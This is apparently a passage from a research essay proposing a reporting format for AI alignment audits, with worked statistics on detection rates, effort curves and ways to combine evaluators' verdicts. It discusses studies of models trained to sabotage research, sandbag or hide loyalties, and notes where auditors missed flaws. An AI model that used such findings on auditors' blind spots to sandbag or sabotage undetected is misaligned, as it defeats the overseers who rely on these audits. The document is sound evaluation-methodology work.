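Developers have an incentive to game any measure they publish. If readers reward long audits, a developer can let an auditor run for thousands of turns without asking anything useful. If readers reward credentials, it can hire auditors with impressive credentials and give them little access. Detection rates are harder to inflate, but a developer could still choose model organisms with obvious flaws. The Anthropic researcher who identified all three saboteurs in two hours was looking for models that nobody had trained to hide. This sort of gaming would be harder if an outside party chose the controls.

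Developers sometimes need others' permission to publish information. In its review, Mythos 5 pointed out that the draft left out two observations related to an incident in outside testing. Anthropic replied that it needed third-party approval to describe them and considered them less worrying than the incident it did report. Developers and evaluators could avoid much of this problem by agreeing before the test on what either may publish. The terms can also be public, as in METR's note about its unpaid agreement and Anthropic's right to edit.

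Mythos 5 also noted that the list of blind spots omitted some gaps that staff had identified, such as limited coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic answered that no feasible number of investigations could characterise behaviour that rare. The calculations for rare events support that answer, but they are also a good reason to list the gap.

Candour also puts developers at a commercial disadvantage. A developer that reports a 30% false-positive rate and a list of blind spots gives critics more to quote than a competitor that reports only a reassuring verdict, even if the competitor's audit was worse. While disclosure is voluntary, developers with weak evaluations have the most to gain from staying silent. Requiring all developers to disclose the same information would remove much of that advantage, and the EU code already has developers document some of it.

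## A reporting format, worked through

Three published proposals each cover part of what readers need to weigh an alignment verdict. Kaur offers a 22-field template for red-team null results, which evaluators fill in once for each type of harm. Gautam and colleagues propose a claim contract, which lists what an evaluation holds fixed, which comparisons it can support, and which conclusions it rules out drawing. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining exactly what a success rate measures, comparing only rates that measure the same thing, checking that the test requests are harmful, and reporting the judge's accuracy for each model and attack.

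All three focus on the test and cover the evaluator in much less detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, goes a little further by covering human participants' time and tools. The format below combines these proposals, with any additions marked "New".

| Field | What to report | Error it prevents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Behaviour sought, what counts as finding it, and the assumed circumstances | Comparing results that measure different things | Kaur; Chouldechova and colleagues |
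| Fixed procedure | Scenarios, scoring rules, auditor and judge versions, settings, reruns | Mistaking a changed test for a changed model | Gautam and colleagues |
| Measured skill | These evaluators' own results on control cases | Inferring skill from job titles | New |
| Effort | Hours, turns, tokens and attempts, both allowed and used | Crediting a search that barely took place | Time allowed from *STREAM (ChemBio)*; the rest new |
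| Tools and access | What evaluators could use and what they did use | Crediting tools that nobody used | Chouldechova and colleagues; actual use is new |
| Prior knowledge | Hints, expected share of flawed cases, earlier work on the model | Mistaking a tip for skill | Chouldechova and colleagues; these details are new |
| Control results | Hit and false-positive rates under the same conditions, and the judge's error rates | Treating every null result as reassuring | Kaur; Chouldechova and colleagues |
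| Unit of trial | What counts as one independent trial, and how many there were | Counting a hundred probes as a hundred trials | Kaur |
| Uncertainty | An interval that allows for shared cases, templates and evaluators | Treating repeats as fresh evidence | Kaur; shared evaluators are new |
| Stopping | The rule set in advance, and why each search ended | Stopping at a lucky moment or leaving out failed searches | New |
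| Claim | The strongest claim the result supports, and nearby claims it doesn't | Reading too much into the verdict | Kaur; Gautam and colleagues |

Eleven fields are still a lot to ask of evaluators. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting framework drawn from a review of 52 papers, warns that evaluators may not adopt a tool that includes fields for information nobody publishes. "Not measured" should therefore be an acceptable entry. Even basic counts are rare. Kaur looked at nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result with exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials. None of the documents gave the information readers would need to account for clustering.

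### The fields that take the most work

Someone has to run the whole procedure on flawed and sound models to get the control results, so Kaur is too optimistic in writing that laboratories already hold all the data the template requires. The same runs can fill in the measured-skill field if the people or agents who do the control audits will also examine the new model. Twenty control cases give only a rough measure. An evaluator who catches 15 of 20 planted flaws has a 95% interval from 53% to 89%, so it usually makes more sense to report a rate for the team than for each member.

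For uncertainty, Kaur recommends an exact interval on the raw counts and a second interval from a model of the clustering. Scores also vary from run to run. On their eight Norwegian scenarios, Gautam and colleagues found that an ordinary model's score from one run was typically 8.3 points (out of 100) away from its ten-run average, while a score from nine runs was within 0.9 points. This doesn't support their conclusion that ten runs are enough, because the nine runs are part of the ten-run average and the two could hardly differ by much. If runs are independent, the 8.3-point figure implies a standard error of about 3.5 points for a ten-run average, so a five-point gap between two models' ten-run averages could easily be chance.

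The claim field should be specific enough to exclude the most likely misreadings. Gautam and colleagues also compared two language models, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 scenarios. The largest Borealis model scored 6.0 points higher than the Gemma model of the same size, and 15.3% of its results were critical failures, compared with 22.8% for Gemma. In the language category, however, Borealis's critical failure rate was 3.8 percentage points higher than Gemma's. These results support the claim that "Borealis had fewer critical failures overall under this auditor and judge", but not the broader claim that "Borealis is safer".

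Evaluators use STREAM's template to report whether a test could provide strong evidence that a model has a capability, that it lacks the capability, or both. Alignment evaluators could report the same for a flaw. A quick search by a few people might prove that a model sabotages research, but it couldn't give much reason to think the model doesn't.

### Findings against effort

Readers can't tell from "twenty-seven flaws identified in 90 minutes" whether another hour would have helped. A curve of findings against effort gives them some idea, if evaluators record their conclusions at set points. Shenoy and colleagues had auditors do this after 30, 60 and 90 minutes in the research sabotage game. Out of 155 chances to identify a planted flaw, auditors had at least partly identified the flaw in 33 at the first point, 35 at the second and 41 at the third.

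The difference between those totals is a net figure. By 90 minutes, auditors had identified 19 flaws they had missed at 30 minutes, but had dropped 11 of the original 33. They had therefore identified a flaw at some point in at least 52 cases, and more than a fifth of those identifications were missing from the final reports. Evaluators should publish one curve for all flaws identified so far and another for those still in the current verdict. A wide gap between the curves suggests that evaluators need help choosing among their findings more than they need extra time. A third curve, for false positives on sound controls, would show whether longer searches also produce more false alarms.

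A curve can flatten before evaluators have found everything. In one record with three major flaws, all five auditors had fully identified one flaw by 30 minutes, but none had identified either of the other two after 90 minutes. Their curve for that record would have levelled off almost at once at one third of the major flaws.

The same auditors contribute to every point on such a curve, so an interval for the change between points is more useful than a separate interval for each point. The score on major flaws rose by 4.3 percentage points between 30 and 90 minutes, with an interval from 0.4 to 9.4. The real uncertainty is larger, because that interval accounts for the choice of projects but not the choice of auditors.

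### Searches that end without a finding

For a search that fails, evaluators know only a minimum time to success, just as medical researchers know only a minimum survival time for patients who are still alive when a study ends. A standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier curve. Suppose six evaluators separately search for a jailbreak, with a limit of eight hours each:

| Hour | Searches still running | What happens | Estimated share that would have succeeded by then |
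|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | One succeeds | 17% |
| 4 | 5 | One loses access to the model | 17% |
| 5 | 4 | One succeeds | 38% |
| 7 | 3 | One succeeds | 58% |
| 8 | 2 | Both reach the limit | 58% |

At each success, the method multiplies the share still without a finding by the fraction of running searches that did not succeed. At hour 5, for example, three of the four running searches continue, so the share without a finding falls from 83% to 83% × 3/4, or 62.5%. The three successful searches took 4.7 hours on average, but the share without a finding does not fall below 50% until hour 7.

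The method assumes that the search stopped at hour 4 had the same prospects as the others. That is reasonable if an access key expired, but not if the evaluator had run out of ideas. The format therefore includes the reason each search ended. When the reason is unclear, evaluators can give a range. Here, the share of searches that succeed within eight hours would range from 3 in 6 (50%) if the interrupted search would have failed to 4 in 6 (67%) if it would have succeeded.

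If nobody finds anything, the curve stays at zero. The evaluators can then report the total hours and the upper bound from the rule of three.

### Changing one condition at a time

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how much its verdict depends on skill, time, tools and prior knowledge. With two settings for each, testing every combination takes 16 evaluations, but the laboratory could instead choose a baseline and change one condition at a time, which takes five. Gautam and colleagues similarly suggest that other groups rerun a published procedure with one component replaced. Several laboratories could share the work this way if they all used the same baseline.

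The choice of baseline matters because the effect of one condition can depend on another. In the audits of secretly loyal models, telling the auditor when the loyalty became active helped only if the auditor also knew which politician the model favoured. If the experiment had started with an uninformed auditor and added one fact at a time, the timing would have seemed useless. Starting from the strongest available conditions and removing one at a time is usually better, and it also shows what a positive verdict depended on.

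The one-at-a-time plan reduces the number of arrangements but not the number of audits needed. If a laboratory can run 80 audits, dividing them into five groups of 16 compares 16 audits with 16 for each condition. Spreading them evenly over all 16 combinations compares 40 with 40 for each condition, because every audit helps to measure all four. A compromise is to run ten audits in each of eight combinations, chosen as a balanced half of the 16. This keeps the 40-against-40 comparisons, but it can't fully separate the ways in which pairs of conditions affect each other.

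### The sandbagging game in the format

The next table fills in the format for the main sandbagging game that Taylor and colleagues reported. "BLANK" means the paper's main text doesn't give the information.

| Field | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is each of five models sandbagging, and on which of five sets of tests? | Same |
| Fixed procedure | Same models and tests throughout; the team chose its own methods | Same |
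| Measured skill | BLANK | BLANK |
| Preparation time | No limit; hours BLANK | BLANK |
| Hours allowed | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Hours used | BLANK | BLANK |
| Tokens and computing | BLANK | BLANK |
| Tools and access | Model weights, transcripts, prompts and probes; no training | Training on up to 16 worked examples |
| Tools used | Mainly transcripts and prompts | One worked example at a time |
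| Prior knowledge | One weaker model known to be sound; nothing about the red team's methods | Also the team's own earlier work, but not its results |
| Expected share of sandbaggers | BLANK | BLANK |
| Hits | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| False positives | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Unit of trial | One team, one game | Same team and models, so not a fresh trial |
| Uncertainty | BLANK | BLANK |
| Stopping rule | Time limit | Time limit |
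| Unfinished work | BLANK | No training of Yew, and none on the two sets of tests that required tools |
| Claim supported | A specialist team can clear a sandbagging model | Training can expose a model that the same team had cleared |
| Claims not supported | Any general detection rate | How much of the change was due to training access |

The game's own thresholds define hits and false positives. The missing intervals would be almost useless, because the exact 95% interval for one hit out of two runs from 1% to 99%, even before accounting for one team having made every judgement.

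The trial game's results can't fill the blank for measured skill, because its models were easier and only one of the three people on the trial team also played in the main game. The number of evaluators is slightly unclear, since the rules describe a blue team of three or four people and the list of contributions names five for the main game.

The blank for preparation may be the most important. The team developed most of its methods before receiving the models, and the time budget didn't include that work. A laboratory that gave a new team 160 hours and no preparation would run a weaker evaluation than this one.

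### Rewriting "no evidence of sabotage"

Suppose a system card contains the sentence "Testers found no evidence of sabotage." For a weak evaluation, an honest version might read:

> Two software engineers each read 40 transcripts of the model's research work, using three of the eight hours allowed. They could not question the model, and nobody told them what forms sabotage might take. Neither reported any sabotage. We have not measured how often they catch planted sabotage or raise false alarms, so this result should barely change anyone's view of the model.

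For a strong one:

> An AI auditor with white-box tools examined the model once, using 1.8 million of the 2 million tokens allowed, and an experienced researcher then spent four hours checking its report. They knew they were looking for research sabotage but not what form it might take. They did not flag the model. The same procedure flagged 27 of 30 models with planted sabotage (95% interval 74% to 97%) and 3 of 30 sound models (3% to 26%). We did not use any of these models to develop the procedure. The intervals treat the models as independent. The result does not cover sabotage hidden better than in our controls.

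A reader who had given sabotage a 50% probability should lower it to about 10% after the strong result, or to 26% if both detection rates are at the unfavourable ends of their intervals. If a few red teams had built all the controls, the intervals would need to be wider.

The researcher's part of the 60 control audits would take 240 hours, the same as the blue team's total allowance in the main sandbagging game. Building the control models would cost extra, but a laboratory could reuse them with other auditors.

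### When verdicts differ

A confirmed finding outweighs any number of null results. But evaluators often disagree about a suspicion nobody has been able to confirm, and a decision-maker then needs a rule for combining their verdicts.

Which evaluator is strongest can depend on the verdict, so the most obvious rule, following the strongest one, can be ambiguous. The next table uses the detection rates of the invented evaluators from the first section. Each multiplier is the factor by which a verdict changes the odds that the model is flawed.

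| Evaluators | Hit rate | False-positive rate | Effect of a flag on the odds | Effect of a null result on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 20% | 20% | × 1 | × 1 |
| Experts | 50% | 10% | × 5 | × 0.56 |
| Experts with white-box tools | 90% | 30% | × 3 | × 0.14 |

A null result is most convincing from the experts with white-box tools, but a flag is more convincing from the experts without them, who raise fewer false alarms. The novices' verdicts are uninformative either way. Suppose the odds of a flaw start out even, and the experts with white-box tools flag a model but the other experts don't. If the groups make independent mistakes, the odds become 3 × 0.56, or about 1.7 to 1, which is a 63% probability of a flaw. If the verdicts are reversed, the probability is 42%. Both probabilities are far too high to justify release if releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as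 an unnecessary delay.

Following one evaluator also discards the others' strengths. In the research sabotage game, GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two flaws that no human auditor had even partially identified, and the humans fully identified one that no AI auditor had fully identified.

A second rule is to rely on the evaluator who most resembles the expected adversary. This makes sense for jailbreaks. If a company mainly fears casual misuse, the time a novice needs matters more than the time a government specialist needs. But thousands of novices can copy an attack that one specialist publishes, so the company should also consider whose methods could spread. For hidden misalignment, the adversary is the model itself, so following the rule means choosing well-hidden controls rather than a particular kind of auditor.

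The third rule is to require agreement, which can mean two opposite things. Take two experts who each have a 50% hit rate and a 10% false-positive rate, and who make independent mistakes. If both must clear a model before release, one flag is enough to stop it, and they stop 75% of flawed models and 19% of sound ones. If both must flag a model to stop it, they stop only 25% of flawed models and 1% of sound ones. The first version is better when a missed flaw would be catastrophic, and the second when false alarms are the main concern.

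Requiring every evaluator to clear a model also makes it harder for a developer to choose a convenient one. However, adding weak evaluators can raise the false-positive rate more than the hit rate. If the novices join the experts with white-box tools and any flag stops a release, the hit rate rises from 90% to 92% and the false-positive rate from 30% to 44%. Agreement is also less reassuring when evaluators share blind spots. Each sabotaged record in the research game had at least 21 reports from humans and AI models, but five of the 17 major flaws did not appear in any report, even partially.

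When control results exist, the best default is to weight each verdict by the evaluator's detection rates, allowing for mistakes that evaluators share. Without control results, if a flaw could be catastrophic, the developer should require every competent evaluator to clear the model and should treat disagreement as a reason for more testing. The developer should choose the evaluators and the rule for combining their verdicts before seeing any results, because otherwise it could pick whichever rule permits the release.
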